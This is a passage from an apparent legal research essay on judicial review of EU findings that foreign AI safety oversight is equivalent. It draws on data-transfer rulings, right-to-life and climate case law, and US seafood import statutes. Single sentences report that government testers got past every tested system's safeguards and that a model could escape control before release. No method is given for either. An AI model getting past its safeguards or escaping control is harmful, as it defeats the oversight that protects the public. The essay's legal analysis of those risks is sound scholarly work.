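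**Bulk collection** means gathering large quantities of signals without first selecting a target. American agencies may do this only outside the United States, including on data travelling from Europe to the United States. They may do it only when targeted collection would not reasonably work. A presidential order limits it to six purposes, such as countering terrorism, espionage and cyberattacks. The president can add to the list, and can keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security.

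No court or independent authority has to approve the collection in advance, but the General Court read Schrems II as requiring only later review. In Big Brother Watch (2021), the European Court of Human Rights had faulted British bulk interception partly because no independent body authorised it. The General Court accepted that this case was relevant, but reasoned that people need fewer safeguards when an agency first gathers data than when an analyst reads it, and that advance approval was only one safeguard among several. This is a generous reading, since the human rights court had listed independent authorisation at the outset among the cornerstones of any acceptable system.

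The finding most relevant to AI concerned **automated decisions**, and the judges reviewed it surprisingly leniently for a strict court. The Commission had relied on a study it commissioned in 2018, which found no evidence that companies in Privacy Shield were making decisions entirely by computer. Latombe argued that AI had since made the study out of date. The judges acknowledged that it did not describe the situation in 2023, when the Commission adopted the framework. They still accepted it, because a 2019 Commission report had broadly confirmed it and Latombe had produced no evidence that things had changed.

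On data security, Latombe pointed out that the framework's duties did not expressly cover companies that merely retrieve data. The judges replied that a company has to retrieve data to use it, and the framework covered use.

### The law as it stood in 2023

The General Court judged the framework only on the law, facts and information available to the Commission when it adopted the decision on 10 July 2023. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Protection des données* (2025), confirms only that protection in the United States was adequate on that date. The court did not consider later events in Washington, such as the removal of several members of the board that advises on appointments to the Data Protection Review Court.

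In Schrems I, by contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that judges examining an adequacy decision must also take account of circumstances that arose after it was adopted. The General Court cited the next paragraph of that judgment, on strict review, but did not mention this passage. It took its own rule on timing from competition cases.

*The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* (Allioui, 2025) calls this a departure from the Court of Justice's approach. The departure can reasonably be defended. In an action for annulment, the court decides whether the Commission acted lawfully at the time, and the action normally begins within two months, so courts usually ignore later events. Schrems I, by contrast, concerned a decision that had been in force for many years. The judges in Latombe also pointed out that the Commission must monitor the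 United States and suspend, amend or repeal its decision if protection deteriorates.

That defence is less convincing because the Court did not limit its statement in Schrems I to preliminary references. The defence also leaves the Commission to judge whether its own decision has become outdated. The difference between the two routes would matter a great deal for AI, where a regulator's tests could become obsolete between the filing of a case and the judgment. A rival developer who sued at once might get a ruling based on two-year-old evidence, while a member of the public who managed to bring a case through a national court could rely on later developments.

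### The appeal

Latombe's appeal to the Court of Justice has four grounds, which the Official Journal of the European Union sets out:

1. The rules on appointing and dismissing the judges of the Data Protection Review Court do not make it independent. Latombe also accuses the General Court of distorting the evidence and giving insufficient reasons.
2. The General Court should have considered the formal status of the text that created the body, because Article 47 requires a tribunal established by law.
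3. Bulk collection needs advance approval. According to Latombe, the General Court misread Schrems II, wrongly dismissed two later rulings on communications data as irrelevant, and drew the wrong conclusion from Big Brother Watch.
4. The president's power to add secret purposes for bulk collection conflicts with a 2015 Strasbourg ruling on Russian surveillance, which required clear rules that people can foresee.

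None of these grounds challenges the rule on timing, and he has dropped his complaints about automated decisions and data security. The Court of Justice could therefore decide the appeal without saying whether judges in an annulment case must consider later events. It had not ruled by mid-November 2026.

The Court may not reach the surveillance questions either. Theodore Christakis, speaking at the Cross-Border Data Forum, expected it to declare the case inadmissible because nothing distinguishes Latombe from millions of other users. Another speaker thought the judges would be eager to reach the merits, though well aware that they might set off another data crisis with the United States. If the Court does find that Latombe lacks standing, the framework will remain, in Nash's words, "legally untested at the Court of Justice".

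A case through the national courts could then settle more than the appeal could. *Datentransfers in die USA* (Rath, 2026) reports that Schrems announced a new lawsuit in July 2026, after the US Supreme Court's ruling on the Federal Trade Commission. If a national court referred it to the EU Court of Justice, Schrems could cite that court's statement on later events from his first case.

### A right does not guarantee a strict result

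The judges in Latombe went through the American rules in detail rather than looking only for plain errors. Those rules had improved since Schrems II, so a court could honestly apply a strict standard and still find that the Commission had met it.

Even so, the judges relied heavily on the Commission's account. About a dozen times, they accepted a description of American law or practice from the Commission's decision and noted that nobody disputed it. Courts often work this way, because applicants have to make their own case. But strict review can then be only as thorough as the applicant's evidence, and the applicant here was a single member of parliament, who could not investigate American intelligence agencies.

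*General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* (Pingen and Wahl, 2025) reports that the ruling surprised data protection organisations. They found it hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's demanding case law on the independence of Polish judges, which the General Court had itself cited. noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers* (2025) describes the framework as structured almost identically to the two that the Court of Justice had struck down. noyb is an interested party, and its description understates the binding powers of the new review body. But Allioui, an academic, also finds the General Court less demanding than the Court of Justice.

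Latombe and the paraquat case weaken the prediction that courts would constrain an AI safety equivalence finding less than an adequacy decision. The rights-based finding in Latombe survived strict review, while the scientific approval in the paraquat case failed a supposedly lenient test. A right still makes a difference when the evidence is mixed, because judges who review strictly can decide for themselves whether the foreign country's protection is good enough. Under manifest-error review, they have to accept any reasonable answer from the Commission.

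### Evidence that judges cannot see

Either kind of review depends on access to the evidence. The Court of Justice dealt with this in Alace and Canpelli (2025), a case about "safe" countries of origin. Italy had taken two Bangladeshi men to a detention centre in Albania. It rejected their asylum claims in a fast-track procedure because an Italian law listed Bangladesh as safe. The law did not give the sources for that assessment.

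The Court allowed governments to list safe countries by legislation, but judges must be able to check whether a country meets the conditions in EU law. Judges and the asylum seeker therefore need sufficient access to the sources behind the listing. Judges can also gather information themselves if they verify it and let both sides comment. The Court based these duties on the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 and on the EU's asylum directive, which required a full examination of the facts as they stood at the time of the hearing.

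A safe-country listing is close to an equivalence finding, since officials declare that a foreign country meets a standard and someone endangered by the declaration disputes it. The same duty could apply to AI if the claimant had a right under EU law at stake. But much of the best evidence about frontier AI is not public, unlike most reports on Bangladesh from governments, the United Nations and human rights groups.

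A developer might let an independent evaluator study its internal data but redact the most informative evidence from the published report to avoid helping competitors. If the evaluator disagreed with the developer's own risk report, a judge with only the published documents would have two conflicting assessments and little of the evidence needed to choose between them.

EU courts can review secret evidence. In Kadi (2013), which concerned a man on a terrorism sanctions list, the Court of Justice held that the authorities could not use secrecy as a reason to keep evidence from the judges. Sensitive material could be withheld from Kadi himself or summarised for him. If an authority did not produce the evidence, the judges had to decide on the material they had. The General Court can also show confidential business documents to the other side's lawyers if the lawyers undertake to keep them secret.

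These procedures work when the Commission holds the evidence. Under an AI safety equivalence finding, the developer would give its test results to the foreign regulator, which might give the Commission only a summary. The finding would relieve the developer of some of its duties to the Commission, so the Commission could have less evidence than before. An EU court could ask a foreign agency for its files but could not force it to provide them.

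Legislators could require more disclosure. EU law gives the public a strong claim to information about emissions into the environment, even if a company considers it a trade secret. In 2019, the General Court relied on that rule when it annulled a refusal to release studies on whether glyphosate causes cancer. There is no similar rule for AI. Copying the emissions rule directly would be unwise, because a detailed account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen could help somebody else do the same. Judges would need to see such evidence in private, perhaps with an independent expert to explain it.

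### Three models out of eight

Take Arden, the imaginary country from the earlier example, before it abolished its tests. Its developers released eight frontier models in the year before the Commission's finding, and its agency tested three of them. A French rival brings an action for annulment within two months, and the General Court accepts that it has standing.

Suppose first that the Commission wrote only that Arden's agency "tests frontier models before release". Judges who review for manifest error would ask whether the Commission had looked at all the relevant facts. Because it plainly had not, they would very likely annul the finding. Judges who review strictly would do the same, so the standard of review would not change the outcome.

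Now suppose the Commission disclosed the figure and explained that the other five models were minor updates of the three the agency had tested. Suppose also that independent experts agreed that such updates seldom add dangerous capabilities. Under manifest-error review, the finding would probably survive, because the Commission considered the problem and gave a reason that the evidence could support. A strict court would ask whether these particular updates were minor, since more training or better tools can make a model much more capable. If the Commission could not show that they were, the finding should fall, because Arden would not have ensured equivalent protection.

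If the experts had instead warned that five untested models were too many, and the Commission had approved Arden anyway because the agency planned to hire more staff, the approval would be hard to defend even under the lenient standard. Under Pfizer, an authority that rejects scientific advice must give reasons of comparable scientific weight, and a recruitment plan has no such weight.

The Commission would have one good argument under either standard of review. Article 55 of the AI Act makes developers evaluate their own models but does not require the AI Office to test each one. If Arden's law made its developers evaluate all eight models to a similar standard, and the agency then checked three of them itself, Arden might be doing more than the EU requires. Strict judges could then uphold the Commission's finding without much difficulty, though they could hardly do so if nobody had evaluated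 the other five models.

This assumes the rival knows the figure. If Arden kept its testing record confidential and the Commission had seen only a reassuring summary, a court that followed Kadi would ask for the underlying reports and count their absence against the Commission. A court that followed Latombe might note that the rival had produced no evidence of untested models and uphold the finding, while still describing its review as strict.

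## Whether the rights to life and health could do the work of privacy

The Court of Justice reviews adequacy decisions strictly because a bad one puts a Charter right at risk. The Charter protects the right to life, though it has no article on dangerous AI models, and a model that helps somebody start a pandemic threatens life more directly than surveillance does. Over almost thirty years, European judges have developed rules on what governments must do to protect people from violent criminals, landfill explosions and, more recently, climate change. If those rulings covered catastrophic AI risk, an AI safety equivalence finding would already have a fundamental-rights basis, and courts might review it more strictly than the first prediction suggests.

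### Life and health in the Charter

Article 2 of the Charter gives everyone the right to life. Article 3 protects physical and mental integrity, mainly in medicine. For example, it requires consent to treatment and bans human reproductive cloning. Article 35 gives people access to health care under the conditions in national law, and requires the EU to ensure a high level of human health protection in all its policies and activities. Article 37 requires the EU to build a high level of environmental protection into its policies.

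A claimant could not use all four in the same way. The Charter separates rights, which people can enforce in court, from principles. Under Article 52(5), judges can use a principle only to interpret laws and decisions that implement it and to rule on whether these are lawful. Life and integrity are plainly rights. The official explanations to the Charter give Article 37 as an example of a principle and refer to the "principles" in Article 35.

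In Glatzel (2014), a German man with very poor sight in one eye wanted a licence to drive lorries. The Court of Justice held that the Charter's article on integrating people with disabilities could not by itself give him an enforceable right. A challenge to an equivalence finding based on Article 35 alone would probably fail for the same reason.

But a principle can matter a great deal when there is legislation to interpret. Residents of Taranto, in southern Italy, asked a Milan court to stop pollution from the Ilva steelworks, and the court referred questions to the EU Court of Justice. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU C-626/22 / Judgment* sets out the 2024 ruling. The Court of Justice read the EU's industrial emissions directive in the light of Articles 35 and 37 of the Charter, and held that authorities must assess a plant's effects on human health when they grant or reconsider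 its permit. It also held that Italy could not keep extending the deadline for protective measures after identifying serious and significant risks, and that a plant posing such risks must suspend operations. The Court used the Charter only for the duty to assess, and based the duty to suspend on the directive itself.

This suggests a modest but realistic route for AI. If the AI Act let the Commission recognise "equivalent" foreign oversight, judges could read that word in light of Article 35, much as they read "adequate" in light of Article 8 in Schrems I. They could then require the Commission to examine specifically what the foreign regime does about pandemic risk. They could also treat an equivalence finding as a decision that implements Article 35, and so use the article to rule on whether the finding was lawful.

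However, the legislature could repeal or reword the clause, and judges cannot enforce a principle without a law or decision that implements it. Article 35 has mostly helped public authorities defend health rules against companies. In Deutsches Weintor (2012), for instance, the Court relied on it to uphold a ban on advertising wine as "easily digestible". Using it to demand stricter rules than the legislature wanted would go much further.

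The right to life is therefore the better foundation. Under Article 52(3) of the Charter, rights that also appear in the European Convention on Human Rights have at least the same meaning and scope as they do there. The Convention's court, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, has ruled many times on what protecting life requires.

### What a state must do to protect life

Many of those judgments concern positive obligations, which are a state's duties to protect people from harm by others. Osman v United Kingdom (1998) concerned a London schoolteacher who became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and in 1988 shot the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police had plenty of warning. The Strasbourg court held that a state violates the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person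 from a criminal, and did not take reasonable steps to avoid it. The family lost this part of the case because the police could not have known that the teacher would kill.

The European Court of Human Rights does not always require an identified victim. If the Osman test were the only one, a claim about a future AI catastrophe would fail, because nobody can name the victims in advance. Öneryıldız v Turkey (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul in 1993, which buried nearby slum houses and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The court held that a state must regulate dangerous activities, public or private, in a way that suits the level of risk. The state must license and supervise them, enforce the rules in practice and tell people about the danger.

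The court has also dealt with attacks on the public. In Tagayeva v Russia (2017), about the Beslan school siege of 2004, it found that officials had known several days in advance that terrorists planned to attack a school in the area around the start of term. They did not know which school, but they knew enough to have a duty to act.

The most useful judgment for AI is the European Court of Human Rights' *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). Since at least 1988, criminal groups, businesses and ordinary people had dumped, buried and burned waste, much of it hazardous, in part of Campania. The Italian state eventually listed 90 affected municipalities, with about 2.9 million inhabitants. In 1997 an informer from one of the criminal groups described the practice to parliament, but the authorities kept his testimony secret until 2013.

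Italy argued that nobody had scientifically proved that the pollution caused any particular applicant's illness, but the judges did not require such proof. The applicants had lived for years in places that the state itself had identified as polluted, and that was enough to show a real and imminent risk. Uncertainty about the exact effects on each person did not remove the state's duty, because investigating the danger was one of its most important tasks and a state could otherwise escape the duty by failing to investigate. FTB Chambers' *Putting Out Fires* (2025) describes the judgment as the first in which the court found that a state had violated the right to life in a pollution case.

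### Climate change and the problem of diffuse harm

Even Campania is a limited area, whereas climate change affects everybody to some degree. This makes climate change the closest thing to catastrophic AI risk that the courts have considered.

Campaigners had their first big success at the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019), in a case brought by the environmental foundation Urgenda. The court upheld an order for the Dutch state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. It relied on the Convention's rights to life (Article 2) and to private and family life (Article 8). The state had argued that the danger was too distant and too general. The court answered that a risk can be "immediate" if it directly threatens people, even if it will take decades to materialise, and that these rights protect the whole population as well as particular individuals.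 It left the choice of measures to the government.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reached a similar result in March 2021 on different grounds. It accepted that the state must protect life and health from climate change, but found that legislators had not clearly failed to do so. The complainants, many of them young, won because the 2019 climate law allowed such high emissions before 2030 that the state might later have to restrict their freedom drastically. A claimant in an AI case could similarly argue that lax oversight now will lead to emergency shutdowns later. This would be hard to prove, because nobody has an estimate for AI comparable to scientists' estimates of how much carbon the world can still emit before reaching a given temperature.

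The Strasbourg court ruled on the subject in 2024, in Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v Switzerland. The applicants were four older women and an association with more than 2,000 female members, whose average age was 73. The women said Switzerland was doing too little about the heatwaves that endangered them.

The European Court of Human Rights rejected the four women's claims. To count as a victim, a person had to show intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for individual protection. The judges set this "especially high" threshold because almost anyone could otherwise sue, and the Convention does not allow people to bring cases simply in the public interest. They thought the women could cope with heatwaves by taking reasonable precautions.

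The court accepted the association's standing, however. An association can bring a climate case if it is lawfully established, has the purpose of defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, and is genuinely qualified to represent them. It does not have to show that any of its members would pass the test for individuals. The court then found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated Article 8 (European Court of Human Rights, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures*, 2024). It did not decide whether the right to life applied.

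Tim Eicke, the only dissenting judge, objected that the majority had created the public-interest lawsuit it claimed to be avoiding. He had a point, because an association can now win on behalf of people who could not bring the case themselves. Darian Pavli, another Strasbourg judge, defends the rule in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026). He notes that legal systems often allow collective claims for harm spread across many people, including in competition, consumer and data protection law.

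Later applicants have mostly lost. Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR's Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* (2026) counts five climate rulings that year, four of which declared the applications inadmissible, and says that no individual has yet met the victim test. The judges repeatedly pointed to missing medical certificates. Müllner v Austria, which was still pending in June 2026, may show whether any individual can meet the test. The applicant is an Austrian man whose multiple sclerosis gets worse in the heat.

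### The argument for AI

A lawyer could use these judgments to build a fairly strong case against a careless AI safety equivalence finding. The lawyer would first argue that developing and releasing the most capable models can put lives at risk. The EU could hardly deny this, since the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health and safety. Under Öneryıldız, the authorities must then have rules that suit the danger and enforce them.

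If the Commission recognised the AI safety system of Arden, an imaginary country whose agency tests models before release, Arden's tests would replace part of the EU's own protection of life and health. If Arden then abolished them, the EU would be relying on protection that no longer existed. A lawyer invoking the rights to life and health would therefore argue that the Commission must check that Arden's system works before recognising it and keep checking afterwards. The Court of Justice derived much the same duties from Article 8 of the Charter in Schrems I.

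The lawyer could rely on the right to private and family life as well as the right to life. KlimaSeniorinnen succeeded under the Convention's version of that right, which the Strasbourg court reads as covering health and well-being. The Charter's version is Article 7, one of the rights on which Schrems won. Maastricht University's *Proving the Obvious* notes that the threshold for violating the right to life is much higher, so a health claim under Article 7 might well be easier. Article 7 may therefore give Europeans some protection from foreign pathogens, in addition to protecting their messages from foreign agencies.

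Legal scholars have done little to develop this argument. Human rights lawyers have written far more about AI's effects on privacy, discrimination and free speech than about mass death. The philosopher Mathias Risse included superintelligent machines in a human rights agenda in 2019, but he was mostly interested in what such machines would mean for the special moral status of human beings.

The most relevant official text is a general comment on the right to life, adopted in 2018 by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a global treaty on civil and political rights. The comment does not concern AI, but it says that states must take all necessary measures to stop the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, including measures to prevent private groups from acquiring them. A state would struggle to reconcile the comment with letting companies release a model that could guide amateurs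 through making a biological weapon. The comment does not bind the EU, but judges at the European Court of Human Rights take such texts into account.

### Whether the danger is real and immediate

Courts have been unsympathetic to people who fear unlikely but enormous disasters. Residents near the Mühleberg nuclear power station in Switzerland wanted a court to review its operating licence. In 1997, the European Court of Human Rights held that they had failed to prove that the plant put them in specific and imminent danger. The case concerned access to a court, so it does not settle what the right to life requires, but it does show the judges' attitude to such fears.

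In 2010, Germany's constitutional court rejected a complaint from a woman who feared that the particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva, would produce black holes and destroy the Earth. The court held that even harm on that scale did not excuse her from explaining coherently how the experiment could cause it.

An AI claimant could give such an account. The woman in the CERN case disagreed with nearly all physicists, whereas many of the warnings about AI come from the companies that build it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Governments also run their own tests, and in December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested. Developers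 that follow the EU's Code of Practice must also send the AI Office a report on the systemic risks of each new model.

This evidence matters because positive obligations depend on what the authorities knew or ought to have known. An official who has read that a model can help with a weapon, and that testers got past its safeguards, cannot easily claim the danger was unforeseeable. After Cannavacciuolo, a government also could not safely plead ignorance because it had declined to test.

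The remaining difficulty is timing. KlimaSeniorinnen relaxed the requirement to a "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life", but still required some closeness in time. A laboratory test shows what a model can do, but not how many people would try to misuse it or when one of them would succeed. At Beslan, by contrast, officials knew the approximate place and date of the attack. The Dutch reading of "immediate" would solve the problem, but it comes from a national court, and the Strasbourg court has not gone quite so far.

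### 45,000 expected deaths

Suppose a new model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to an event that kills a tenth of the EU's roughly 450 million people. The event would kill 45 million people, so the expected number of deaths is 45,000, more than twice the number who die on the EU's roads each year.

For each resident, though, the risk is 1 in 1,000 multiplied by 1 in 10, or 1 in 10,000. If the figures are for a single year, that is a little over double the average person's risk of dying on the road. Most people would find this risk unpleasant but not alarming, and a judge who asked the resident of Lyon for evidence of a grave personal danger would probably find it insufficient.

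The same number of expected deaths gives each person a much stronger claim when fewer people bear the risk. If a chemical plant gave each of 90,000 neighbours a one-in-two chance of dying, the expected deaths would also be 45,000, but any one of the neighbours could bring an excellent case. If a small workshop exposed 50 neighbours to a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, the expected number of deaths would be 0.005. A test based only on individual risk would treat one of the workshop's neighbours the same as the resident of Lyon, although the Lyon resident's case involves nine million times as many expected deaths.

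An AI disaster would also strike everyone at once or not at all. In the example, nobody dies in 999 cases out of 1,000, and there are no early victims with medical certificates who could bring a test case. The Strasbourg court normally examines a violation after it has happened and accepts claims about future violations only in highly exceptional circumstances. A judgment after the disaster would do little for what might be tens of millions of victims.

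The rule on associations could fix much of this, because an association can represent everyone at risk without showing that any member is in exceptional danger. But in Cannavacciuolo, the Strasbourg court confined that rule to climate change and refused to let several environmental associations sue over the waste in Campania. Pavli's reasons for the rule would apply to AI at least as well as to the climate, since the harm is just as diffuse and possibly irreversible. But because the court would not extend the rule to a polluted region with known victims, an association concerned about AI should not rely on it.

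Judges also have good reason to be wary of calculations like this. The 1-in-1,000 figure is invented, and experts disagree about the real figure by far more than a factor of ten. At one in a million, the expected deaths fall from 45,000 to 45. A court that based its ruling on such a number would in effect be choosing between experts' guesses. It could more safely ask whether the Commission had obtained the best available estimates and explained how it used them.

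### Causation and the choice of measures

A lawyer for the Commission would argue that its finding would not directly cause any deaths, because a careless developer, and usually also a criminal, would have to act first.

The Strasbourg court has largely rejected this objection. A state's duty to protect life can apply even when third parties cause the harm, as with the shooting in Osman and the buried waste in Campania. Claimants also do not have to prove that the harm would not have happened if the state had acted. In KlimaSeniorinnen, the court said it is enough that reasonable measures "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". Switzerland pointed out that its emissions were a tiny share of the world's, but the court held that each state is responsible for its own share. Under the "real prospect" test, a claimant would need to show only that the missing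 evaluations might well have caught the dangerous capability.

The evidence would still be weaker than in the climate cases. The Strasbourg court could rely on the findings of the UN's climate science panel, which none of the governments in the case disputed. The closest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, for which about 30 governments nominated expert advisers. It treats weapons and cyberattacks as serious risks but records wide disagreement about how likely humans are to lose control of AI, so a claimant would be wise to concentrate on weapons.

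The state's freedom to choose its own measures, which the Strasbourg court calls the margin of appreciation, is a more serious obstacle. In KlimaSeniorinnen, the judges gave governments little freedom over whether to set proper climate targets but a lot over how to meet them. They could be strict about the targets because governments had already committed themselves to carbon neutrality. Governments have not agreed on a similar goal for AI, or on what level of risk is too high.

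In December 2025, the court also dismissed a complaint from people who wanted Austria to ban the sale of fossil fuels. It held that Article 8 does not entitle anyone to a particular measure of their choice. By the same reasoning, the resident of Lyon could not insist that EU officials test each model themselves. The Commission could reply that relying on Arden is its chosen way of protecting her.

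She would do better to challenge how the Commission reached its decision. In Greenpeace Nordic v Norway (October 2025), a case about oil exploration in the Barents Sea, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state must carry out a timely and comprehensive assessment in good faith, based on the best available science, before it authorises an activity that could seriously affect people's health. Norway won because its law required a full assessment later, before any oil production could begin. An equivalence finding might excuse Arden's developers from EU evaluations, in which case the Commission could not defend a superficial assessment by promising a better one before release.

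This would give the resident roughly what manifest-error review already offers, including a duty on the Commission to gather evidence and take it seriously. But because the duty would come from the right to life, which is primary law, the Parliament and the Council could not abolish it by amending the AI Act, and judges would have a reason to examine more closely whether the Commission had met it.

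### When the danger comes from abroad

The European Court of Human Rights has refused to let people sue foreign governments over climate change. In Duarte Agostinho (2024), young people in Portugal brought a case against Portugal and 32 other states. The court held that the other states had no jurisdiction over them, and it ruled the same way in 2025 in two cases brought by young Italians. Even if Arden belonged to the Convention, a similar claim against it by a resident of Lyon would fail too.

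But she would not need to sue Arden. Her complaint is that European authorities let an untested model into the market where she lives, and she is within their jurisdiction. Her case is simpler than a climate case in one respect, because the EU can control which models companies offer in its market but not how much China emits. If the company kept the model out of Europe, she would have little to complain about, since the finding would then make no difference to the risk.

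She would have more trouble finding the right court. The EU has not joined the Convention, so nobody can bring a case against the Commission in Strasbourg. She could sue France for applying the finding, but she would then face a rule from Bosphorus v Ireland (2005), which concerned an aircraft that Ireland had impounded under EU sanctions. When a member state only does what EU law requires, Strasbourg presumes that it has respected the Convention, because the court considers the EU's protection of human rights equivalent to its own. This presumption is itself a kind of equivalence finding, and a claimant can rebut it only by showing that the protection was "manifestly deficient".

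The Charter gives her right to life at least the same content as the Convention does, but it does not import Strasbourg's rules on who can sue. In the EU courts, she and any association would still face the standing rules that defeated the families in Carvalho. The rights to life and health could therefore change what judges consider in a case, but they would do little to help anyone bring one.

### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

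A new treaty could eventually strengthen the link between AI safety and human rights. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and includes the Strasbourg court, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 16 requires countries to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those measures must take account of the severity and likelihood of harm and require testing before first use "where appropriate". Countries must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

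Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights, including a way to complain to the authorities. It was plainly drafted for people like rejected job applicants. Someone who fears a future catastrophe would first have to persuade an authority that a violation had already occurred.

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. This does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. China has not signed.

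Once in force, the treaty would bind the EU's institutions and rank above ordinary laws such as the AI Act. In theory, this would stop the Parliament and the Council from lowering their standards too far. But EU judges strike down a law for breaching a treaty only if the treaty's wording is precise enough, and the phrase "where appropriate" is not very precise.

Joining could still count in a country's favour. In data protection, the GDPR requires the Commission to consider a country's international commitments, and its preamble singles out Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty. Membership helps but is not decisive. The Commission has found Japan and New Zealand adequate although neither has joined, while Turkey has joined but has no adequacy decision.

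A future AI clause could treat the AI treaty in the same way, but membership would be weaker evidence. The treaty does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also mostly exempts research on unreleased systems, although a model can be stolen or escape control before release. No court enforces the treaty, but countries report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss their progress and make recommendations.

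Countries can also choose whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies, which build nearly all the most capable models, or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". The EU declared that it would apply the duties through the AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. Two countries could therefore comply with the treaty while one required developers to test for biological weapons and the other relied on voluntary promises. The Commission would have to read each country's declaration and the law behind it before giving membership any weight.

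## Whether ordinary statutes can supply the discipline instead

If the Charter gives little protection against catastrophic AI risk, legislators could still write limits on equivalence findings into an ordinary law. The United States has done this for seafood imports. Two statutes ban seafood caught in ways that endanger sea turtles or marine mammals, with exceptions that depend on whether foreign protection is comparable to America's. Judges have ordered import bans and set aside a comparability finding in cases where nobody relied on a constitutional right to protection.

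### Shrimp and sea turtles

Sea turtles drown if a shrimp net holds them underwater for too long. Since 1987, US rules have generally required shrimp trawlers in turtle waters to fit their nets with a metal grid that steers turtles out through an escape hatch. In 1989 Congress put pressure on foreign fleets too, through section 609 of a spending law, which the appeals court judge Clevenger (2002) quotes in full in *Turtle Island Restoration Network v. Evans*. From May 1991, section 609 banned imports of shrimp caught with technology that may harm the turtles. A country is exempt if the President certifies each year either that its regulatory programme and its boats' average rate of turtle capture are comparable to those of the US, or that its fishing grounds pose no threat to turtles.

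The government applied the ban only to the wider Caribbean region. In 1992 Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, sued to have the ban applied everywhere and to enforce a part of section 609 that required the government to negotiate turtle treaties. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Earth Island Institute v. Christopher* (1993), the appeal court rejected the treaty claim because the Constitution leaves negotiation to the executive. The judges also said that only the Court of International Trade, a specialist federal court, could hear the claim about imports.

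The group sued again in the U.S. Court of International Trade, with a Georgia fishermen's association among its co-plaintiffs, and won in *Earth Island Institute v. Christopher* (1995). The court ordered the government to apply the ban worldwide. It concluded that officials had limited the ban to the Caribbean because they feared the economic and political consequences, not because they honestly read the statute that way. It later refused to give the government an extra year to comply.

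The government then began admitting individual shipments from uncertified countries if the exporter declared that the boats had used the grids. Campaigners wanted whole fleets covered, since a turtle that escapes one net can drown in the next. The trade court sided with them several times, but the appeals court reversed it in 2002. Clevenger pointed out that the statute bans shrimp "which have been harvested" with harmful technology, and a shipment caught with grids does not fit that description. He also concluded from the Senate speeches that the sponsors mostly wanted to protect American shrimpers from cheaper competitors. One of the three judges dissented, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2003.

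India, Pakistan, Malaysia and Thailand meanwhile challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization. Its appeals body ruled in 1998 that a country could have such a law, but that the United States was applying it in a discriminatory way, partly by insisting on a programme identical to its own. The United States then asked for a programme "comparable in effectiveness" instead, and won a second ruling in 2001. An AI clause that made foreign countries copy Article 55 of the AI Act could face a similar objection.

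### Porpoises, dolphins and 2,500 fisheries

Under the Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972, the government "shall ban" fish caught with technology that kills or seriously injures marine mammals "in excess of United States standards". The government did not fully apply this rule for more than fifty years. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, petitioned for action in 2008 and sued with two other groups in 2014. The settlement led to a 2016 regulation that requires a country to obtain a "comparability finding" for each fishery that exports to the United States. But the regulation gave every foreign fishery a "one-time only" exemption of five years, which officials then extended by another four, according to the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Lutnick* (2026).

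The vaquita, a porpoise found only in Mexico's Gulf of California, did not have that long. About 15 remained in 2018, and they were drowning in gillnets, which hang vertically in the water. The three groups asked for an immediate ban, and four months later the trade court judge Katzmann (2018) ordered one in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Ross*. The government had argued that its duty began only when officials found, under their own regulation, that a fishery exceeded American standards. Katzmann answered that the word "shall" in the statute left no discretion and that an agency cannot exempt itself from a statute by writing a regulation. In his view, the government also had the law backwards, because the ban applied by default and foreign evidence could only lift it.

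The government appealed, banned imports from only one of the four fisheries, and asked the court to dismiss the case as moot. But in March 2020 it adopted a wider ban than the court had ordered (Katzmann 2020, *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Ross*).

Campaigners for New Zealand's Māui dolphins, of which about 50 survive, have gained less from their court victories. The trade court banned imports of some New Zealand fish in November 2022, but lifted the ban in April 2024 because the US fisheries agency had issued a new positive finding. Choe-Groves (2025), in *Māui and Hector's Dolphin Defenders NZ Inc. v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, set that finding aside as arbitrary. The agency had justified it in seven pages with little evidence, and had ignored New Zealand's own statement on its application form that it had no overarching regulation to bring marine mammal deaths from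 fishing close to zero. The judge did not order an immediate import ban, though, and a week later the agency published new findings for every country.

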